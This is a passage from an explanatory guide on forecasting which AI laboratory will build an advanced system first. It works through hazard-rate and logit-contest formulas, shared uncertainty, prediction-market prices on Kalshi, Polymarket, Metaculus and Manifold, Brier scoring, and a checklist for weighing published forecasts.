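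For an AI laboratory, the first stage might be automating its own research. Suppose lab A reaches that milestone at a rate of 20% a year and lab B at 10%, and that each then builds the final system at 50% a year. A initially has a 66% chance of building the final system first. That chance rises to 92% if A automates its research first and falls to 14% if B does. News about an intermediate milestone can therefore change the forecast far more than another small lead on a benchmark.

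### Step 3: head starts and shared uncertainty

Forecasters often find it easier to estimate when a laboratory will finish than to estimate its hazard rate. Suppose they expect A to finish six months before B. Each date could be wrong, with an error that follows a bell curve and has a standard deviation of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the chance that A finishes first is:

P(A before B) = Φ(d / (s√2))

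In this formula, d is A's expected lead, s is the standard deviation of each laboratory's independent error, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With d at 6 and s at 12, A's chance is 64%.

But much of the uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive affects every laboratory. The problem may be harder than anyone expects, or a shortage of memory chips may slow everyone down. Such delays move both dates without changing their order. Suppose each date is still uncertain by 12 months, but only 4 months of that uncertainty is independent of the other laboratory's. (Independent errors combine through their squares, so the shared part is about 11.3 months.) The shared part cancels out when the dates are compared, and A's chance of finishing first rises to 86%.

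A forecaster can therefore be very unsure when the system will arrive and still fairly confident about who will build it.

Some evidence suggests that the shared part is large. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters moved the median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and a second forecaster's date moved by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software engineering staff. The leads between laboratories are much shorter than these shifts. Since GPT-4 lost first place on Epoch AI's index, the longest lead has been a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1.

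The comparison is rough, because a change of mind doesn't measure error and an index of released models misses leads that laboratories keep to themselves. It still suggests that treating all the uncertainty about dates as independent, as in the 64% calculation, would underrate the leader.

The same formula can convert a lead in computing power into a probability. The comparison of American and Chinese computing power implied that a laboratory with 50% more computing power than a rival would be about two months ahead. That lead gives the laboratory a 64% chance of finishing first if each laboratory's finishing date has an independent error of 4 months, but only a 55% chance if the errors are 12 months.

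Shared uncertainty can be added to hazard rates too. Vickers replaces each laboratory's share of the total with

P(i is first) = h_i^ρ / (sum of all h^ρ)

where ρ (rho) is 1 if the laboratories' luck is independent and grows as their luck becomes more closely linked. Vickers also defines a correlation parameter, (ρ − 1)/ρ, which runs from 0 for independent luck to 1 for identical luck. Halfway along this scale, ρ is 2. For the three laboratories in step 1, the results within five years are:

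| First within five years | Independent luck | Correlation parameter of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 30% |
| B | 19% | 11% |
| C | 13% | 5% |
| Nobody | 37% | 54% |

Shared luck raises A's chance from 50% to 66% when there is no deadline. With the five-year deadline, it lowers A's chance slightly, because the laboratories are more likely to fail together. B and C lose the most, because much of a trailing laboratory's chance depends on the leader having bad luck that the others don't have, and shared luck makes that less likely.

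How much additional laboratories shorten the expected wait for a first success depends on how independent their luck is. If four laboratories each had a success rate of 10% a year and their luck were independent, the first success would take 2.5 years on average. If their luck were identical, the average wait would be ten years, the same as for one laboratory.

Shared delays can change the ranking. A delay of several years would give newcomers time to enter and fast-growing laboratories time to catch up, as B does in step 2. Treating shared delays as cancelling out works best when the expected delays are short compared with the time a rival would need to change its position.

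### Step 4: from arriving first to winning the market

An investor may care less about who arrives first than about who ends up with the customers. Gan's model of a race between laboratories includes a rule for this, called a logit contest. A laboratory that arrives at date T, measured in months, wins the commercial prize with probability

P(i wins the prize) = e^(−κT_i) / (sum of e^(−κT) over all laboratories)

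Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a higher κ (kappa) makes arriving early a bigger advantage. If κ is 0, the winner is random, regardless of arrival dates. If κ is very large, the first to arrive almost always wins, as in Tan's model. Only the gaps between dates affect the odds, so delaying every laboratory by the same amount leaves them unchanged.

Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.46. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then wins the commercial prize with probability 2.46 / (2.46 + 1 + 1), or 55%. Gan states that this is not the probability of arriving first. In the example, the laboratory has already arrived a year before the others, but it still loses the prize 45% of the time because customers can switch to a later product.

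Someone who is confident about who arrives first may be much less confident about who wins the market. In step 3, A had an expected lead of six months over B. Gan's contest uses fixed dates, but a forecaster can average its result over uncertain ones:

| Independent error in each date | A arrives first | A wins the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 64% | 58% |
| 4 months | 86% | 61% |

Knowing more about the order of arrival adds 22 percentage points to A's chance of being first, but only about three to its chance of winning the prize. With a κ of 0.075, a lead of a few months does little to improve the chance of winning.

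The value of κ is the weak point, because Gan fitted it to an assumed level of research spending rather than to sales or market shares, so it changes with assumptions that have little to do with customers. When Gan assumes that the final stretch of development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, κ rises to 0.096, and the laboratory with a one-year lead wins the prize 61% of the time.

Lowering the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75% to 25% has a much larger effect. Gan's equations then imply a κ of only about 0.01, because laboratories facing less danger will race for a smaller prize. The same one-year lead would give a 36% chance of the prize, barely above the one in three that each laboratory would have if all arrived together. Whether customers stay with an early leader surely doesn't depend this much on the danger of catastrophe. The formula can help an investor think about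 a lead's commercial value, but the investor should set κ from evidence about how often customers switch.

### Varying the inputs and reporting a range

A forecaster who publishes a 32% chance that A will be first within five years should also show how much that estimate changes with different inputs. The simplest way is to vary one input at a time and leave the others as they were in step 1.

| Input | Values tried | A's chance of being first within five years |
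|---|---|---|
| A's rate | 5% to 20% a year | 18% to 52% |
| Combined rate of B and C | 5% to 20% a year | 35% down to 26% |
| Growth of B's rate | None, or doubling every year | 32% or 24% |
| Correlation parameter | 0 to 0.75 | Between 30% and 35% |

A's own rate matters most, so further research should start there. If that rate is below 6%, B overtakes A as the favourite. The correlation parameter hardly affects A's chance by this deadline, but it would matter much more in a forecast for B or C, or for A with no deadline.

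Changing one input at a time can hide the effect of several being wrong together. If A's rate is 5% and its rivals' combined rate is 20%, A's chance is 14%. If the two rates are swapped, it is 57%. Both combinations may be unlikely, so the forecaster should give each combination a probability instead of treating the extremes as typical. With many uncertain inputs, a computer can draw a set of values thousands of times and record which laboratory wins each run. It should draw the shared error once per run and apply it to every laboratory, or the simulation will treat a common delay as several independent ones.

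For a single bet, the forecaster still needs one number, the average over these possibilities. (The same applies to averaging over technical routes.) If A's rate is equally likely to be 5%, 10% or 20%, its chance of being first within five years is the average of 18%, 32% and 52%, or about 34%. The forecaster could report "about a third, and between 18% and 52% depending on A's rate". This is more informative than 34% alone because a reader who knows something about A can choose a different part of the range.

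### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas don't account for methods spreading between laboratories. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. This gap shows that a lead in released models gives little lasting protection, although it doesn't measure copying directly, because open-weight developers also make their own discoveries. Suppose that copying shortens A's expected lead over B from six months to two. With independent errors of four months, A's chance of finishing first falls from 86% to 64%, which cancels all the benefit of knowing that most of the uncertainty is shared.

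Theft would be more sudden. If B stole the files of A's best model, the two laboratories might be equally advanced the next day. A forecaster who gives such a theft a 10% chance, and thinks A and B would then be equally likely to finish first, should lower A's chance from 86% to 82% (0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.5). The change is small because the theft is unlikely. A forecaster who learns that it has happened should lower A's chance to 50%.

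Staff who change jobs can take knowledge with them, which lowers one institution's rate and raises another's. If a team's move from A to B changes the rates in step 1 from 10%, 6% and 4% to 8%, 8% and 4%, the total is still 20%. The chance that somebody succeeds within five years stays at 63%, so a forecast of the arrival date alone would not show the change, but A's chance of being first in that time falls from 32% to 25%.

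Publication can remove a lead altogether, as it does in Gan's model when every laboratory shares its findings immediately. A laboratory that waits three months to publish keeps a three-month lead if its rivals catch up as soon as they read the results. With Gan's κ of 0.075, that lead raises its chance of winning the prize against two rivals level with each other from 33% to 39%.

The rates in step 1 are fixed, but rivals also react to one another, and a company that sees no hope of catching up may stop trying. In one model by Fudenberg and colleagues, two firms would both lose money if they kept competing until one made the discovery. If the follower can never get ahead, even a tiny head start for the leader makes the follower drop out at once. If B dropped out of the race in step 1, A's chance with no deadline would rise from 50% to 71%.

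The result holds only if the follower cannot overtake the leader and both firms know it. Fudenberg and colleagues find that competition continues if firms learn about their rivals' progress only after a delay, since a follower can then catch up before the leader responds. AI laboratories keep much of their work secret, and several have regained the lead on public indices after losing it. A trailing laboratory is therefore less likely to drop out early, although one that runs out of money might have to stop whatever its prospects.

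### Formal models and structured judgement

All of these formulas need inputs that a forecaster has to judge, such as how much a better internal model should raise A's rate, or how many months of uncertainty the laboratories share. The argument for asking well-informed people directly instead is that they can use evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, such as a rumour that a team is about to leave.

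Tom Davidson's 2021 model of when AGI might arrive shows how the same evidence can lead to different probabilities. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, Davidson treated each year since the field of AI began in 1956 as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. Every year without AGI lowers the estimate of that chance. If someone starts with an estimate of 1 in 100 and gives it little weight, 100 failures reduce it to 1 in 200. If they give it ten times as much weight, the same failures reduce it only to 1 in 110.

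Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 depended on what he counted as a trial. His central estimate was 4% when each trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was a 1% increase in total research effort, and 15% when it was a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. His low and high estimates ranged from 1.5% to 25%. The most influential input was the chance of success on the first trial. He chose it by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical problems, and the choice of comparisons was a matter of judgement.

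The model showed how much decades of failure should lower an estimate, and it made the most important assumptions visible, so a critic could change one and see the result. But it left out how close existing systems were to AGI, which is most of the evidence a forecaster would want to use in 2026. Leaving out that much evidence can make even a consistent formal model badly wrong.

Unaided judgement has the opposite weakness. It can draw on everything a person knows, but the resulting probabilities may be inconsistent. Suppose a panel of experts gives a 50% chance that somebody builds the target system within five years, and a 60% chance that A is first if somebody does. Asked separately, the panel gives A a 40% chance of being first within five years. The first two answers imply 30%, so the panel has to change at least one of the three, and only its members can decide which.

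A sensible procedure uses judgement for the inputs and arithmetic to combine them. Each panel member first writes down the chance that anybody succeeds by the deadline, each laboratory's share if somebody does, and how much of the uncertainty the laboratories have in common. They do this before any discussion because people tend to move towards a confident colleague's estimate. The members then explain their largest disagreements and revise their figures privately, and the formulas produce the forecast from the revised figures.

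If the panel still distrusts the result, it should look for the reason before overruling the formula. Suppose the members accept the rates in step 1 but feel that A's chance with no deadline is about 65%, not 50%. They may be overconfident in the favourite, or they may believe that the laboratories will mostly succeed or fail for the same reasons. With a correlation parameter of 0.5 to reflect that belief, Vickers's formula gives A 66%. The panel can then use evidence to debate how strongly the laboratories' outcomes are correlated.

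## Checking the comparison against existing forecasts

After assigning probabilities, a forecaster can check them against other people's forecasts. A large difference is a reason to review the evidence if both forecasts are about the same event, but often they aren't. Before using a published number, the forecaster should find its target system, success condition, candidates, deadline and judge.

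Many forecasts leave out some of these criteria. Altman's forecast that OpenAI will have AGI internally by the end of 2026 has a clear deadline, but he alone decides what counts as AGI and whether OpenAI has built it, and outsiders may never see the system. The forecast also covers only OpenAI, so it gives no probability that Anthropic or Google will build AGI earlier.

### Forecasts of who builds AGI first

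The most direct forecast of a winner is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened on August 7, 2025 and closes on December 31, 2075. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, has been the favourite throughout.

| Date | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Everyone else | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 61 |
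| November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% | 61 |
| June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% | 78 |

The Metaculus figures had barely moved by November, but by June Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Alphabet lost only two points and OpenAI lost none, so most of Anthropic's gain came from candidates outside the top three. In June the "other" option stood at 10.5%.

A small crowd's forecast can change a lot when new people join. If Metaculus took a plain average and the first 61 people had kept their November views, the 17 newcomers would have had to give Anthropic about 58% each to produce the June figure. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a smaller change of opinion could have been enough. Later in 2026, the question had 98 forecasters, according to Metaculus, compared with about 1,900 for its question on when general AI will arrive.

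Metaculus also displays these percentages beside other questions, without the rules for settling them, so anyone who copies them from there does not know what counts as AGI or who would judge a disputed claim. The site's question about when AGI will arrive includes demanding tests, such as assembling a model car, but those tests may not apply to this question.

Because the question has almost fifty years to run, its percentages are close to each company's chance of being first if anyone eventually succeeds. Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI is November 2030, which implies a 50% chance that it arrives by then. Alphabet's chance of being first by that date would therefore be 0.5 × 0.331, or about 17%. This assumes that both questions define general AI the same way, and that Alphabet's share is the same whether general AI comes early or late. The second assumption is doubtful,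 because newcomers would have more time if it came late.

Forecasts on related questions provide a rough consistency check. Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group responsible for the first AGI will belong to a for-profit corporation, and 11% that it will be part of a government project. The forecasts for Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic totaled 81% in June, which fits within the 87%. If they had totaled 95%, at least one of the forecasts would have needed correcting.

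Manifold's play-money traders had a different favourite. In November 2025, the prices in *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* were 29% for OpenAI and Microsoft together, 24% for Google DeepMind and 12% for Anthropic. The order was the same in April, when the prices were 31%, 20% and 16%.

The rules explain some of the difference from Metaculus. The Manifold market pairs OpenAI with Microsoft and requires the winner to reveal its system publicly. The system must match human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, although a widespread consensus among AI researchers can override that test. If nobody qualifies, the market pays out on whoever is furthest ahead in 2030, which also favours companies that are strong now. Traders on the same site can disagree too. The Information reported that two other Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite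 to develop AGI first.

### Markets on the best model of 2026

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, use real money. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders usually read a price of 66 cents as a probability of about 66%.

On Kalshi, people can bet on which company will have the best AI on December 31, 2026. On August 14, prices implied a 66.2% chance for Anthropic, 14.5% for OpenAI and 9.4% for xAI, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026). By then people had traded more than $8.7 million of these contracts.

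"Best" means first on LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. A user sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena then uses the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo system in chess, to turn the votes into scores. On an Elo scale, the chance that a user prefers model A to model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

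In the week of November 9 to 15, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall ranking with 1,526 points, and Anthropic's best model was fourth with 1,507, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). By the formula, a 19-point lead means users would prefer Carbon's answer to the Anthropic model's about 53% of the time. The Kalshi contract can therefore resolve in favor of a company whose model users only slightly prefer.

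Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* quotes the rules of the contract, which the trading app carries. The contract is settled using the version of Arena's ranking with "style control" removed, so Arena does not correct for the length and formatting of answers. A model can therefore gain from writing longer, better-formatted answers even if they are no more accurate. Ties on rank go to the model with the higher score, then to the one with more votes, and finally to the one released earlier.

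The favourite has changed with the rankings. In late January, Solflare showed Google's Gemini at 51% and xAI's Grok at 24%. By April, it showed Anthropic's Claude at 51% and Gemini at 26%. In August, Google was not among the top three, but IT之家 reports that it took first place on Arena in October and still held it at the end of November. The August price is now useful mainly as a record of what traders believed at the time.

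Another Kalshi contract covers the best coding model at the end of the year. The winner is the model with the highest average score on the programming tasks in LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions are regularly rewritten so that models can't memorise the answers. In June, Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* listed prices of 62% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 6% for Google. By late August, traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic.

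商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that a panel of eight disagreed with the Kalshi market. The panel's median forecast was 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. Seven members thought the most likely cause of an upset was that OpenAI had not yet released a version of its GPT-5.6 models under Codex, its brand for programming models. The article calls the group an "AI panel" of experts but doesn't name the members, who could be people or AI models, so nobody can check how accurate their past forecasts were.

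The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that have no contract on Kalshi. If one of them finishes first, all nine contracts become worthless. This is a real possibility, because Abacus.AI had no contract and was fifth on LiveBench, about three and a half points behind Anthropic. By the panel's figures, a set of one contract on each of the nine companies would be worth 90.5 cents, though it might look certain to pay a dollar.

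### Why the figures can all be right

Metaculus forecasters favour Alphabet to build AGI, and Kalshi's traders favoured Anthropic to have the most popular released chatbot on one day. These forecasts do not contradict each other, because they are about different events. Leading on that day is some evidence about who will build AGI. A forecaster can estimate a company's chance of building AGI if it leads and if it does not, then average the two estimates, weighted by how likely each case is. The same method works for technical routes.

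Suppose Anthropic has a 30% chance of being first to AGI if it leads Arena at the end of 2026, and an 18% chance if it doesn't. Using Kalshi's 66.2% chance that it leads, its overall chance of being first is 0.662 × 0.30 + 0.338 × 0.18, or 26%. That is almost exactly what Metaculus forecasters gave Anthropic in June. The 30% and 18% are invented, but the example shows that someone could consistently believe both the Kalshi and Metaculus forecasts.

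Different rankings can also have different leaders at the same time. IT之家 notes that in the week when Google led Arena's overall ranking, Anthropic led Arena's ranking for front-end web development. PYMNTS reported Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index that same week. OpenAI does worst on Arena. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) shows that OpenAI won none of Polymarket's 15 monthly markets from August 2025 to October 2026, all of which were based on Arena. Yet OpenAI led Epoch AI's index at the start of both January and July 2026.

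Even two markets on the same ranking can pay out differently. Polymarket's monthly contracts are bets on companies, while Kalshi's are bets on particular models. In July, September and October 2026, every model Kalshi had listed lost, but Polymarket paid out on Anthropic twice and on Google once. According to DeFi Rate, under the December rules Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, so a change between those times could also produce different winners.

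The coding panel and Kalshi's traders do disagree, because both are forecasting the same LiveBench result. If the panel's 35% estimate is right, a contract that pays $1 if Anthropic wins loses a buyer 25 cents on average at the market price of 60 cents. The result will not show conclusively who was right, because a win is only 1.7 times as likely on the traders' estimate as on the panel's, and a loss is only 1.6 times as likely on the panel's estimate as on the traders'. Finding out which group forecasts better will take many such questions.

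### Scoring forecasts after the event

Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = sum over answers of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for all the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that puts 100% on a wrong answer scores 2.

The ARC Prize is a competition in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles that are much easier for people. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, offered six named organisations and "another organization" as possible answers. The correct answer was "another organization".

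| Answer | Final forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29% | 0 | 0.084 |
| Another organization | 28% | 1 | 0.518 |
| Google | 17% | 0 | 0.029 |
| Anthropic | 9% | 0 | 0.008 |
| xAI | 9% | 0 | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 0 | 0.004 |
| Meta | 3% | 0 | 0.001 |
| Total | 101% (rounding) | | 0.65 |

Someone who gave each of the seven answers the same chance would have scored 0.86. The crowd did better even though its favourite was wrong, because it had given "another organization" 28%. If it had also put that 28% on OpenAI, it would have scored 1.37. The crowd had only 23 people, and 0.86 is easy to beat, so the result is modest evidence of skill.

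The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance of happening. Reporting 30% gives them an expected score of 0.42. Reporting 50% to appear cautious raises it to 0.50, and reporting 0% to appear decisive raises it to 0.60. Lower scores are better, so they can expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

A very good score can come from forecasting late. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) asked who would lead Arena on November 14, 2025. The crowd's final forecast gave Google, which won, a 93% chance, for a score of 0.007. But the crowd made that forecast at the deadline, when Google was already in first place. Predicting Google's win was harder in December 2024, when the question opened and OpenAI was in first place.

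Longer-range forecasts depend more on luck. In January 2026, the crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) gave Google a 41% chance of leading Arena on November 13, 2026, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14% and Anthropic 13%. Google led that week's ranking, so the forecast scored 0.44, compared with 0.83 for equal odds (lower is better). Had the deadline been at the end of September, when Anthropic led, the same forecast would have scored 1.00, worse than equal odds.

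Polymarket's traders did worse. Kubinec's *Prediction markets* reports that at the end of 2025 they gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June. Anthropic won both months, according to DeFi Rate. These errors are closer to one mistake than two, because Anthropic took the lead in February and kept it through September.

A forecaster can compare such records with the simple rule that the current leader will still be ahead at the deadline. On DeFi Rate's list of 15 monthly winners, this rule is right 12 times out of 14 one month ahead, but only 2 times out of 9 six months ahead. The six-month periods overlap, so they are not nine separate tests, but they still suggest that someone forecasting Arena's leader six months ahead should give the current leader much less than the 74% that Polymarket's traders gave Google for three months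 ahead.

All of these questions were about rankings or a competition, not AGI. A crowd that forecasts Arena well has shown that it understands model releases and users' tastes. It is unknown whether that skill carries over to forecasting a system nobody has built, and it may be decades before forecasts on the Metaculus question can be scored.

### Thin trading

The price of a contract that hardly anyone trades can be almost meaningless. At one point, a contract on whether xAI would have the top-ranked model by the end of 2026 stood at 51 cents, up 26 cents in a day. But Orrery's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* shows that people had traded only $13.39 of it in the previous 24 hours, and that the best offers to buy and sell were 84 cents apart. If 51 cents was the midpoint, those offers were 9 and 93 cents. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model* lists placeholder names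 such as "Company B" at 50 cents with no trades.

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) argues that both theory and practice show that markets become more accurate as more people bet. But a platform's overall size doesn't show how much people trade any one contract. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* puts sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume. In October 2026 people traded about $4.2 million in Polymarket's monthly AI contracts and only about $97,000 in Kalshi's.

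Large markets can also attract people who know little. Kubinec points out that Polymarket and Kalshi advertise heavily to ordinary bettors, who are unlikely to have privileged information. At the end of 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being acquired within a year and OpenAI 29%. Kubinec thought these odds implausible because both companies were so expensive. Both have since filed to go public.

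People with inside knowledge might correct such prices. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and Kalshi's rules forbid such bets. Astral Codex Ten reasonably argues that insider trading hurts other traders but should make prices more accurate. This is probably true for a model's release date, which dozens of employees may know. Insider trading helps much less with predicting who will build AGI in 2035, because nobody knows that yet.

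### Long waits and biased prices

A long wait for payment lowers the price of any contract. If savings earn 4% a year, a promise of $1 in January 2076 is worth about 15 cents today. A contract that pays $1 then if Alphabet is first would be worth only about 5 cents to a buyer who gives Alphabet a 33% chance. Read as a probability, that price would be far too low, unless the platform pays interest in the meantime. Metaculus avoids this distortion because its forecasters don't buy contracts, but they have less reason to work hard on a question when any reward may be half a century away.

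The same wait can keep unlikely candidates overpriced. If a company with no chance of winning trades at 11 cents in a market that ends in three years, a trader who bets against it puts up 89 cents to get back $1, a return of about 4% a year. The trader could earn that from savings with less trouble, so nobody has much reason to push the price lower. An 11% price on an unlikely candidate in a long market may therefore reflect interest rates more than anyone's belief in the candidate.

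Evidence from elections suggests a bias in the other direction. HR NEWS (2026) describes an analysis by the Campaign for Accountability, a Washington watchdog group, of Kalshi's odds on the day before 645 primary contests. In the races the group classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the prices implied, so an underdog priced at 20 cents would have about a 26% chance of winning. HR NEWS cautions that this is a single analysis from an advocacy group. Elections are also not much like AI development.

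To correct for bias, a forecaster could collect resolved AI contracts that traded at about 20 cents with a similar amount of time left before their deadlines, and count how many paid out. This would be better than adding a few points to every outsider or every favourite, because the biases may point in opposite directions.

### Company leaders' forecasts

Leaders of AI companies can benefit when people expect their companies to win. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports that Anthropic's planned listing could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and that prediction markets are influencing how ordinary investors bet on such listings. A 1% rise in Anthropic's valuation would be worth $15 billion to $20 billion. A leader may also sincerely overrate a project after spending years on it.

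But industry leaders have seen internal models and failed experiments that outsiders haven't, so ignoring their forecasts would waste information. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader suggests asking workers and technicians, who might say more off the record but would also be biased, and using old news reports to check how accurate leaders' past predictions were.

A leader's admission against the company's interest deserves more weight. OpenAI's statement that its September pause was a real competitive setback is more informative than a prediction that OpenAI will win, which the company might make whether or not it was ahead. Adding up the leaders' claims is another check. If the heads of three laboratories each privately give their own laboratory a 50% chance of being first, the total is 150%, so at least one of them is too optimistic.

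### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a forecast

A forecast can be useful evidence even when it can't serve as a direct estimate. For example, Kalshi's contract can't give the probability that Anthropic builds AGI first, but it can help in estimating that probability.

1. Does the forecast concern the same target system? If the target is undefined, reject the number. If it is a narrower system or a ranking, use it only as evidence.
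2. Do written rules say what counts as success and who decides? Reject a forecast that its own author will judge, unless the author has committed in advance to a test that others can repeat.
3. Do the answers cover every outcome, including "nobody" where there is a deadline? Check what happens if an unlisted company wins, and who gets the credit in a merger or partnership.
4. What are the deadline and the assumptions? Convert a chance that applies "if somebody succeeds" into a chance by a date before comparing the two. Do the same for a forecast that assumes no pauses or new laws.
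5. When did people make the forecast? Look for a newer figure if the leading models have changed since then.
6. How many people contributed, and how much did they trade? Reject a market price if the gap between buyers and sellers is larger than the difference you are trying to measure.
7. What does the forecaster gain from being believed? Give more weight to statements that cost the speaker something.
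8. How well have the same people forecast similar events at a similar distance? Compare their Brier scores with equal odds and with the rule that the current leader stays ahead. If they have no record, keep the forecast but give it little weight.
9. Does the number still differ from your own after these corrections? If so, look for the piece of evidence or the assumption that explains the gap before changing either figure. Averaging the two is reasonable only if you can't find one and have no reason to trust one forecaster more.
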